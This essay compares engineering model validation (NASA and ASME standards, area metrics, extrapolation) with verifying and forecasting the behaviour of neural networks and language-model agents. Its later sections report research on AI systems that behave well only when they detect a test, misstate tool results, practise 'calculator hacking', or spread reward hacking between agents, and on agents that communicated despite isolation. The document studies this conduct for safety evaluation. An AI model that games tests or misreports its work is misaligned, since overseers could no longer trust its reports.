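This is a problem for any rule that passes a model when it shows no detectable difference from the measurements. NASA's minimum requirement is some overlap between the uncertainty ranges of the model and the measurements. In the example, the 95 per cent ranges are about 100.5 to 109.5 watts for the simulation and 96 to 104 for the experiment, so the model meets the minimum. If the experimenters had measured the heat to within 0.4 watts, the ranges would not have overlapped and the same model would have failed. Such a rule is safe only with a separate limit on the size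 of the error and its uncertainty.

V&V 20 avoids the problem because it does not pass or fail models. *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) says that validation under the standard estimates the model error, whether or not the result meets anyone's requirements. Konikow and Bredehoeft would have had little reason to object, since this comes close to what they called model testing.

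In the handbook that accompanies its standard, NASA (2026) considers a model validated when it meets criteria that the project set in advance and the project understands the uncertainties in the results. NASA wants the criteria set before testing so that budget and schedule pressure cannot influence what counts as acceptable. It also treats calibration as part of validation, a practice that Konikow and Bredehoeft criticized. But it warns that a tuned model may fit its data and fail elsewhere, and it suggests holding back some of the data to check the tuning.

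### Comparing whole distributions

One measured value is often not enough to validate a model, because supposedly identical parts differ. Beams from different batches of steel bend by different amounts, and a good model should predict the spread as well as the average. In 2008 Scott Ferson, William Oberkampf and Lev Ginzburg proposed the area metric, which compares the predicted and observed distributions. It is the area between their cumulative curves, which show the share of results at or below each value.

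Suppose a model predicts that every beam will bend by 10 millimetres, and three real beams bend by 9, 11 and 12.

| Range (mm) | Predicted share at or below | Observed share at or below | Area between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 to 11 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 11 to 12 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The total is 4/3, or about 1.33 millimetres. When the prediction is a single value, the total is the average size of the errors, which are 1, 1 and 2 millimetres.

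The V&V 20 method gives a different impression of the same beams. Their average is 10.67 millimetres, so E is −0.67. The uncertainty of an average of three such values is about 0.88, which is larger than the error, so even with no other source of uncertainty, these measurements could not show that the model gets the average wrong. Which of the two measures is more useful depends on the application. Someone designing a bridge with hundreds of beams may care mostly about the average, but someone hanging a load from one beam needs to know how far that beam might depart from the prediction.

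The area metric counts all the scatter in the data against a model that predicts a single value. This is fair if the beams really differ, but if they are identical and the scatter comes from a poor measuring device, even a perfect model gets a bad score. The engineer has to know where the scatter comes from, and with three measurements this is usually a guess. Eça, Dowding and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the V&V10.1 and V&V20 Modeling Error Quantification Procedures*, applied the procedures of the two ASME standards to one tapered beam whose material varied in stiffness. Both aim to estimate the modelling error, and an engineer who reports a result has to say which procedure produced it.

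Neither metric determines whether 1.33 millimetres is acceptable. Sargent (1996), in *Verifying and Validating Simulation Models*, recommended that modellers specify the required accuracy before or very soon after they start building a model.

### How much evidence a decision needs

V&V 40 addresses how much testing is enough, a question that V&V 20 leaves open. ASME (2026), a brochure on the whole series, states the principle that a model's credibility should match how much a decision relies on it and how bad a wrong decision would be. Engineers first state the question they want to answer and the model's context of use, meaning the exact job the model does in answering it. They then rate the model's influence on the decision and the harm from a wrong decision, and these ratings determine how demanding the tests should be.

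ASME's worked example is a model of the tibial tray, the metal plate at the top of the shin bone in an artificial knee. Trays come in many sizes, and repeated loading can crack them. The model simulates a standard laboratory fatigue test to find the size most likely to fail, which the maker then tests physically. For this purpose, the model only has to rank the sizes correctly. If it underestimated every stress by 20 per cent, the maker would still test the right tray. If the model replaced the physical test, the same error could put a weak implant into patients, so the maker would need much stronger evidence that the model was accurate.

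According to NASA, V&V 40 borrowed several ideas from the agency's standard. NASA rates a model's influence on a decision from 1 (negligible) to 5 (controlling), and the consequence of a wrong decision from negligible to catastrophic, which includes permanent disability or death. A model with at least moderate influence on a potentially catastrophic decision is a clear candidate for the full standard. If the influence or the consequence is low enough, the scheme does not call for the project to follow the standard. Projects may adjust the scales.

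NASA also grades the evidence for validation from 0 to 4. At level 1, experts have checked the conceptual model against the problem. At level 2, some important results agree with measurements from a representative system. At level 4, all the results agree with measurements of the real system in its real environment, over its full operating range. NASA's example of level 4 is a model of how shadows affect the solar panels of the International Space Station. Engineers could compare it with video and measured currents from the station, which circles the Earth every hour and a half.

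Together, these scales call for the most evidence where the least exists. NASA calls a model's influence "controlling" only when there are no data on the real system or a similar one, and no other model to compare it with. Such a model can hardly get above level 1 for validation. This is a reasonable way to push a project to collect data, which also reduces the model's influence, but it cannot help much with a repository, whose long-term behavior cannot be observed in advance.

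Sargent disliked scores in general because they hide subjective judgements, make people overconfident, and can let a model with a serious defect pass. NASA partly addresses this objection by telling its engineers not to combine scores for different factors, so a perfect score for documentation can't offset a lack of validation.

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance that applied a similar scheme to AI models. It covered models that produce evidence for decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, but not models used for drug discovery. A company would define the question and the context of use, then rate the risk by how much the model influenced the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. It would plan how to establish the model's credibility, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide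 whether the model was adequate for that context of use.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model predicts which trial participants are at low enough risk to go home after a dose. The model alone makes the choice, and a wrong choice could kill someone, so the model's risk is high. In another example, an AI system checks how full the vials are on a production line. A badly filled vial could also harm a patient, but the manufacturer measures a sample from each batch as well, so the model has less influence and its risk is lower. If a model is inadequate, the company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, or narrow its context of use.

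The FDA issued the scheme as a draft for public comment, and even its final guidance does not bind companies. The draft sets no general pass mark. Like the six-step strategy of the American and Swedish nuclear regulators, it helps people decide where to focus their effort but leaves them to judge when they have done enough.

### Where the measurements stop

Each of these metrics describes a model under conditions where measurements exist. A model's validation domain is the set of conditions under which it has agreed with measurements, and its application domain is the set of conditions in which people will rely on it. Oberkampf and colleagues at Sandia wrote that the application domain can lie inside the validation domain, partly overlap it, or lie entirely outside it. Sandia's engineers often faced the third case because they had to predict, for example, what a nuclear weapon would do in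 a crash followed by a fire.

V&V 20 covers only the accuracy of a simulation at the points where there are data. ASME describes anything between or beyond those points as "a matter of engineering judgment". ASME's newer VVUQ 20.1 combines the discrepancies at many points into one measure, but it still requires a measurement at each point.

Oberkampf and Christopher Roy later proposed a way to estimate a model's error beyond the tested conditions. The engineer calculates the area metric at each tested condition, fits a line through the values, and extends the line to the application. The engineer then widens the prediction by the extrapolated value, plus a margin for the uncertainty of the fit. This is better than assuming that the error stays the same, but it relies on the error continuing to grow as it did across the tested conditions.

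In high-speed flight, a model's errors can be very different from what its low-speed errors suggest. A simple model treats air as a perfect gas, whose molecules never break apart. Suppose, using invented figures, that this model overestimates the temperature behind a shock wave by 1 per cent at Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound), 2 per cent at Mach 3 and 3 per cent at Mach 4. A straight line through these figures gives an error of about 30 per cent at Mach 32, roughly the speed at which the Apollo capsules returned from the Moon. In a standard textbook calculation for that speed, the perfect-gas formula gives about 58,000 kelvin, five times the roughly 11,600 given by a model that allows for the molecules breaking apart. An engineer could not have predicted this from the low-speed errors, because air molecules hardly break apart at low speeds.

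Aerospace engineers avoid this mistake because they know the chemistry of hot air, and no statistical treatment of the low-speed data could have replaced that knowledge. Similarly, the Coachella Valley model's fit to the old water levels held no information about how dry sediment would fill. A validation domain also includes only the variables that someone thought of. An engineer may test a part over the full range of loads and temperatures and still leave out its age.

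NASA has to use models outside their validation domains more than most engineers do, since it often builds only one of a spacecraft and can seldom test it in flight. Its handbook accepts this, but says that the physics in the model and all the sources of error then matter more, and that engineers should extend the domain by further testing whenever they can. If a prediction beyond the data later proves correct, they may enlarge the domain to include it. In NASA's grading, a use outside the validation domain cannot get the top mark, so decision-makers at least know that the model is untested under those conditions.

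Babuška and Oden concentrated instead on the uncertainty of the input data, which they thought engineers must quantify before judging a model valid or invalid. This is necessary, but it covers only quantities already in the model. A perfect-gas model, for example, has no input for molecules breaking apart. A PyUncertainNumber page describes how one team entering a 2026 aerodynamics challenge added an explicit allowance for extrapolation to its allowances for inputs, measurements and the form of the model. Somebody still has to choose the size of such an allowance without data from the conditions it covers.

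The gap is wider for simulators that learn from data. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, contrast conventional modellers, who derive equations from physical laws, with machine-learning systems, which find relationships in examples. These relationships may not be causal. Engineers often use learned simulators as fast substitutes for slow conventional ones, and the substitutes inherit the originals' simplifications and add errors of their own.

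Jakeman and colleagues use the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland to illustrate the domains of verification, calibration, validation and application. Modellers can verify a simulator on simple ice sheets, for which they can calculate the full solution. They calibrate it on the glacier's present surface speed, and validate it on how fast the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, has moved over the last decade. The application is to predict the loss of ice by 2100. At each step the processes become more complicated and the data scarcer, and there are no data for the last step. Jakeman and colleagues recommend that modellers write down all four domains at the start and check how far they differ, so that people do not rely on the model outside the conditions in which it has been tested.

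When a conventional model leaves its validation domain, engineers can still argue that mass and energy must balance. A simulator trained only on examples may violate even those balances. Developers can reduce the problem by building physical laws into the training, but only where they know the laws. NASA's handbook advises checking whether the training data include abnormal conditions, whether the network has learned coincidental patterns, and whether the data were so clean that the model will fail on noisy real inputs. It also notes that developers often publish a model's internal values but not its training data, which can make a proper evaluation impossible.

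ASME's web page *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* lists a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, but the 2026 brochure includes no standard from it.

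## Whether a deployed neural network is an open system

In 1994, Oreskes and colleagues argued that nobody can verify a model of an open natural system, and added that the same no doubt held for many "artificial intelligence models". They gave no example or argument for this addition. At the time, the phrase might have meant a program built from hand-written rules, or a simulation of human reasoning. Today most people would take it to mean a neural network, a program that calculates its output using a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples.

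The conclusion does not carry over directly to a chatbot, which usually does not describe another system as a groundwater model does. The chatbot is the system whose behaviour people want to predict, so it corresponds to the aquifer, and a prediction about it, usually based on tests, corresponds to the groundwater model. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the trained network, the network in use, and the behavioural prediction are open.

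### The trained network

Once training stops, the network is a fixed function, and its owner can list every number in it. Nothing about it is unknown in the way the conductivity of a buried gravel bed is. Oreskes and colleagues accepted that a numerical model can contain closed mathematical parts that people may be able to verify. A trained network, treated purely as mathematics, is such a part, so the argument from closure gives no reason to doubt a proof about it.

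Researchers can prove that a network meets a specification, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set. Testing cannot establish this if the set is infinite, but a calculation with ranges sometimes can. For example, a tiny network might have one input, x, and two units. One unit calculates the larger of 0 and x, the other calculates the larger of 0 and −x, and the output is their sum. Someone might want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2, but this range is too wide to prove the claim. If the verifier splits the range of x at zero, one of the units is always 0 in each half, so the output is at most 1 for every input in the range.

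The best tools use cleverer versions of the same two steps, and their makers compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is the organisers' report on the latest contest. The main track had 3,373 problems, on networks with a few hundred to 138 million parameters. The winning tool settled 3,164 problems within the time limits, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding an input that broke it in 1,182. This success rate probably overstates how well the tools work in general, because the competitors voted on which problems to include.

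Many of the properties are modest. Typically, the verifier has to prove that no tiny change to a particular photograph would change the network's answer. One of the networks in the contest labels 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small pictures correctly. A leading tool could prove for only 66 per cent that the label would stay correct if every colour value shifted by up to 0.8 per cent of its range.

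Properties about language are harder to state. One set of verification problems concerns small networks that classify sentences, for instance to detect when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Separate software first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in a box in this 30-dimensional space that contains the sentence and a collection of paraphrases. A proof holds for the whole box, but some points in the box match no sentence, and a paraphrase nobody thought of may lie outside it.

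Language models are much larger than any network in the contest, and they choose their answers at random from a probability distribution. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) calculated provable bounds on the chance that an answer obeys a fixed rule, such as a ban on revealing private information. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, one prompt at a time. Their program explores the most likely answers first and checks each one when it is finished. If the finished answers that obey the rule have a total probability of 0.5, and those that break it 0.2, the chance of an acceptable answer is between 0.5 and 0.8, whatever the remaining answers contain. If the developer requires 0.9, the model has already failed on that prompt. But harmfulness has no complete formal specification, as Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge, so the guarantee covers only the chosen rule.

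A proof about the function may also not quite hold for the computer that runs it, because computers round numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect and exploit the precision and order of a machine's arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. The networks were designed to mislead verifiers, and an ordinary network is unlikely to do so. Still, the result supports the philosopher James Fetzer's 1988 objection to program verification, which Oreskes and colleagues cite. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm but not about what a physical machine will do when it runs.

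### The network in use

A deployed network receives whatever its users type. If it works as an agent, it also runs programs, searches the web and exchanges messages with other agents. The developer may change its instructions or replace its weights. A deployed network therefore has all the main kinds of openness that Oreskes and colleagues found in groundwater models: unknown inputs, influences that the description leaves out, and a system that changes.

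How much this matters depends on the network's job. The contest included 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers about the aircraft as input, and physics limits their values, so a proof over the whole range covers most of what the network will encounter. Another problem concerned the stability of a small drone under a network's control. To state it, the researchers added a second network that imitates how the drone flies. A proof about the two networks therefore applies to the imitation drone. Whether the real drone flies the same way is the kind of question hydrologists had about aquifers, and only measurements can help answer it.

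General-purpose agents are at the other extreme. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of agents built on language models, found no method that met all five of its criteria: never approving a plan that breaks the rules, approving every plan that keeps them, working at a realistic scale, capturing what the instructions mean, and leaving the agent useful. Software can translate a written instruction into a formal rule, but the rule is often grammatical and wrong, so a proof based on it gives false assurance. Only monitoring agents while they run has reached commercial use, and its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one of the studies, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task.

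Even a test environment may be more open than its operators believe. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents were communicating with one another in an evaluation that was supposed to isolate them.

### The prediction

Suppose a developer picks 3,000 conversations at random from those a network will have, and the network breaks no rules in any of them. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand or more, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. This is ordinary statistics and does not require understanding the network.

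The inference assumes that the test conversations come from the same population as future ones and that the network stays the same. These are auxiliary hypotheses about the network in use, like the assumption of equilibrium in a geochemical model, so the prediction is about as open as the use it covers. Predicting that the network will give nearly the same answers to the same 3,000 questions tomorrow is very safe, but predicting that no stranger will ever persuade it to help with a fraud is not.

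Passing the tests does not prove that a network is safe, any more than matching well measurements proves that a groundwater model is true. The value of a pass again depends on whether an unsafe network would have failed. Adding questions that safe and unsafe networks would both answer correctly provides no further evidence, however many there are.

A failed test of a neural network can be much more informative than a failed test in hydrology. When tools in the verification contest disagreed, the organisers ran the proposed counterexample through the network. If the output violated the specification, the property was false, apart from borderline cases that depend on rounding. A hydrologist whose forecast fails has to work out whether the measurement, the pumping record or the model was at fault. An agent can also fail because of a broken tool or a faulty scoring program, but the developer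 can fix the fault and rerun the same task.

### Networks that pass the same tests

The argument from rival models, which philosophers call underdetermination, has a close equivalent in machine learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These networks may behave differently under new conditions, and the developer cannot tell from the usual test score which one they have.

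Their simplest example is an epidemic model rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, not β or D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. But in the standard epidemic equations, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5 per cent in the second. The 10-kilometre aquifer had the same problem, because the well levels determined only the ratio of recharge to transmissivity.

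D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the problem in real systems. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. All 50 had an accuracy within a fraction of a point of 75.9 per cent. They also built 1,000 simple formulas to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data. The formulas were about equally accurate on the mostly British population that supplied the training data, but their accuracy varied far more among other people. A formula's accuracy on the first group barely predicted its accuracy on the second, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

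Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of misleading training data. In an example of misleading data that D'Amour and colleagues describe, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Every network trained to do well on those pictures would tend to rely on the ink. With underspecification, whether a particular network makes a mistake is partly luck, because the data do not force it.

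Later work has found the effect in language models, and also some limits to it. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) describes a language model that researchers fine-tuned twice with different seeds. Both versions were right 60 per cent of the time, but their predictions matched in only 20 per cent of cases. This must be an extreme example, since two models each right 60 per cent of the time have to agree on at least 20 per cent of the questions.

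Underspecification matters to individuals even when the average is stable. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that when a company retrains or replaces a network, the same person may get a different decision. The paper separates this from cases where equally accurate models reach the same answer from different evidence. Testing only the answers cannot detect a difference in evidence, which may matter as soon as conditions change.

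*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct parallel with the two aquifer models. In its experiment, a language model of about 110 billion parameters chose ships for trading runs. One copy first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples of the same kind, in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. In test cases where the two conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time. The training examples could not distinguish the two motives, just as the well levels could not distinguish the two aquifer models. Like a pumping test, the conflicting cases revealed the difference.

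Baines and colleagues also changed 164 of the 8,192 examples so that they favoured profit. The copy given text about the charter then followed it only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, however, its answers still described the rules correctly, and ranked them above profit, about as often as those of the copy that obeyed them. The trading world was fictional and the researchers built the copies to differ, so the figures do not show how commercial systems behave. But the experiment shows that asking a network what it would do, though a plausible test, can miss a large difference in what it does.

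*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the general point as a theorem. Suppose that one network always follows a rule and another follows it only when something in the prompt suggests a test. If every test contains that clue, both networks produce the same results, however many tests are run. Testers learn only that the network is one of those that behave well under such tests. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to behave like the second network, so such networks can exist.

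The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, since observations that are identical under two hypotheses cannot favour either. Its practical importance depends on how often real networks recognise tests and act differently, and on whether testers can remove the clues that reveal a test. The theorem applies only to tests of behaviour. Santos-Grueiro thinks evidence from inside the network could help, and a network's developer, unlike a hydrologist, can inspect every part of the system being studied.

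Some evidence suggests that underspecification becomes less severe in larger networks. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) compared fifty training runs of language models in five sizes and found that, apart from a few outlying runs, training went much the same way whatever the seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of models trained from different seeds become more alike early in training and then diverge. Only the larger models' predictions later converge again. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, found that larger models could also be more consistent about individual cases. Sending the cases on which equally good models disagreed to a doctor removed the measurable disagreement.

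These findings are encouraging about typical inputs, but Fehlauer and colleagues found better agreement on common and grammatical words than on rare words and content words. Tests also cover rare situations least, and an average over many words can hide disagreement there. Networks can also differ in ways that changing the seed doesn't cover, as in the trading experiment, where the two copies had been given different text.

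### How a network differs from an aquifer

A neural network is easier to inspect and test than an aquifer. Oreskes and colleagues observed that to know an aquifer's properties perfectly, one would have to dig all of it up. A developer can read every weight without disturbing the network, make a thousand copies, change one word of a prompt, and run the test again. Experimenters at Las Cruces watered a strip of soil for 70 days to get one result, while a developer can run millions of tests in less time, including deliberately strange ones. Developers can also train rival networks to see whether a proposed test would tell them apart.

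The developer knows every weight in the network, but nobody has a short law that predicts its behaviour from them. The laws that govern groundwater are well known even where the local numbers are not, so de Marsily could appeal to mass balance and Darcy's law when a model had to go beyond its data. No comparable principle constrains how a chatbot responds to an unfamiliar request, so a prediction beyond the tested conditions has less to support it.

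Unlike an aquifer, a network may also detect signs that it is being tested. Developers now replace their leading networks every few months, whereas the aquifer under a valley will be much the same in twenty years. Nobody therefore needs to forecast a chatbot's behaviour over 10,000 years, and a developer can compare a prediction with the outcome within weeks, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters' corrections accumulate because the atmosphere obeys the same physics every year. Lessons about one network apply to its successor only as far as the two are alike, and the training runs with different seeds suggest that their similarity has to be measured each time.

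People also respond to a network, and sometimes to predictions about it. If a company announces that its chatbot refuses a certain request, some users will try to find a wording that it accepts. Farmers respond to groundwater in a similar way, deciding how much to pump partly by looking at their wells, but unlike some chatbot users, they are not usually trying to make a forecast fail. A failure rate measured on randomly chosen conversations may therefore greatly underestimate the rate among people searching for failures.

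### Open, closed or badly put

The best argument for calling a deployed network closed is that its surroundings affect it only through its input. A language model reads a limited number of tokens, the pieces into which software divides text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000, there are about 10 to the power 5,000 possible inputs. That is far too many to check, but the number is finite, and the weights fix the probabilities of the answers to each input. Whatever users, tools and other agents do, the network receives one of those inputs. On this view, the network is open only in the sense that we don't know which input comes next.

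This is right about the text that the network produces, but whether the text does harm usually depends on circumstances outside the network. A command to delete a folder is harmless if another copy exists and disastrous otherwise, yet the network's input may be the same in both cases. To specify which commands are safe, someone would have to describe the folder, the backups and the people who need the files, and that description is an open model in the 1994 paper's sense.

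The argument for calling the network open is simpler. Harm happens in use, when the network's inputs are unknown and its environment changes. But Oreskes later accepted that openness is a matter of degree. The label covers both the collision adviser with five inputs and an agent with a web browser and a company's passwords, so it is little help to someone who has to approve one of them.

The question has no answer until someone specifies which object it is about. Oreskes and colleagues similarly objected that the Department of Energy's 1986 definition of validation conflated a general computer code with the model of a particular site. They pointed out that a code without a site's data is only a template, so it could not represent a real place even in principle. "The model has been verified" is just as unclear when it could refer to a proof about the weights, a good record in use or a low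 failure rate in tests.

A drawback of naming the object a claim is about is that a developer can choose whichever one is easiest to defend. A proof about a small classifier may be correct while customers rely on an agent that contains it. The developer then also has to argue that the property proved for the classifier is enough for the whole agent, and this argument must account for the users, the tools and the next update.

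## How predictions of AI behaviour have compared with behaviour in use

Hydrologists checked the accuracy of their forecasts ten or twenty years after making them. An AI developer can check its predictions within a few weeks. Before releasing a language model, it can record how often it expects a certain failure, or that it expects none, and then count how often the failure occurred in use. Developers publish many test results but have seldom published this comparison.

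### What a clean test rules out

A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, so it does not support the simplest prediction, that a failure never seen in testing will not happen in use. After n independent trials without a failure, the limit is about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, or about one in a thousand for the earlier example of 3,000 clean conversations. This is because the chance of seeing no failures is close to e to the power −pn, where p is the failure rate, and falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3.

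If people use the system ten million times a day, an upper bound of one failure in a thousand uses allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show this. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that every failure is noticed. If the software that grades the answers catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. It also assumes that the trials are independent, which can fail badly when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how reward hacking, cheating on a task to pass an automated check, spreads between agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents,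 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

A developer who tests agents one at a time therefore learns little about a team of them. Testing whole teams gives fewer independent trials than there are agents. Forty runs of a 256-agent network with no cheating involve 10,240 agents, but if one agent's cheating can lead the others to cheat, the n in the formula is closer to 40. The developer could then say only that cheating breaks out in fewer than about 7 per cent of networks.

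### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that finds no harmful answers can still provide information about how likely a model is to give one. Language models choose their answers partly at random, so a prompt that the model refused once might get a harmful answer one time in a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for each test prompt. They found that the highest probability grows with the number of prompts, and that its logarithm shrinks toward zero by roughly the same factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold.

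Suppose, with invented figures, that the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.00034 of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 0.018. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −8 and −4. If the logarithm keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the most dangerous of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.14, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 0.37. Someone who sends 100,000 prompts should therefore find one that gets a harmful answer much more often than any prompt in a test of 1,000.

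To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts as the test and forecast the worst result among as many as 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72 per cent of the time. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the test prompts. The average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some errors must have been much larger.

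In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for the key information. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The experiments simulated deployment by drawing the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they tested the method on a larger number of prompts but not on different kinds of prompts. This resembles the easiest of Klemeš's tests for river models, in which the modeller predicts another stretch of the same record. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model and that users find new uses for it. Their largest extrapolation was a factor of a thousand, and a popular chatbot would require a much larger one.

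Examples are needed to show what a rare failure would look like, and not only how often it happens. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for making a model produce realistic transcripts of a chosen behaviour. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, which draws ordinary answers from the model until enough of them show the behaviour and then trains a copy of the model on those. The baseline is reasonable for a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers, but for one that occurs once in a billion it would have to draw too many answers to find enough examples.

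### Replaying real conversations

The nearest AI equivalent of a post-audit comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user. They had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way.

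They did this for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and registered their forecasts and scoring rules publicly. The later measurement covered about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
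| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Reasoning that it is being evaluated | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts were very good. The one about tools would have warned the company of a threefold increase. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. For the last three rows of the table, it would have been better to assume that the new model would behave like the old one than to use the forecasts.

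The replay method was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall score was no better. Its advantage was in categories where the rate changed substantially. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts are most useful for these categories, although nobody knows in advance which they will be.

The replay method did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, 13 of the comparable rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the usual tests correctly predicted 7, about as many as chance would give. For the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance.

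Because the forecasts were registered, readers can see how much the result depends on later work. Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts before the release, and these did not significantly beat either the no-change assumption or the usual tests. They then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts after the release, before looking at the measurements. The new forecasts clearly beat the usual tests. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the comparison figures, which weakened their case. Employees of the company ran the study, but they reported the unfavourable numbers in full.

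### Why the replay missed

A forecast of this kind can go wrong because users start asking for different things, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release, much as one might rerun an old groundwater model with the true pumping figures. The largest errors remained, so changes in what users asked were not their main cause. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspected the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and said they had since dealt with the problem. A forecast for a later model could show whether they were right. As in the Blue River basin, the two kinds of error sometimes partly offset each other.

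The study also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than 0.00286 per cent of replies, and the search after release found none. This threshold is 20 divided by 700,000. It is well above the 3/n limit for a test that finds no failures, because Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would detect a behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. At ten million replies a day, a new failure could occur 286 times a day without exceeding the threshold. They give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of one million would probably miss.

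The comparison also left out business customers, the programming interface, the coding agent and conversations with attached files, and it replayed only the next reply. The same graders judged the forecast and the outcome, so a failure they cannot recognise would be missing from both, and the two would still agree.

Agents are harder to replay, since their actions depend on files, websites and other programs, and an untested model should not be given access to the real ones. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the responses of these tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. When this imitator could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time and records of past responses, another model could no longer tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The simulated misbehaviour rates for a model already in use were also close to the real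 rates. These results are encouraging, but the simulation reproduced behaviour that was already known, and the study's figures for the next model, GPT-5.5, are forecasts.

Outsiders do not have access to a company's conversations with its AI models, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, asked whether public conversations could be used instead. Williams and colleagues report the results for a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. The forecasts from public data correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time. An independent auditor could use such forecasts as a rough check on a developer's claims.

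### Models that recognise a test

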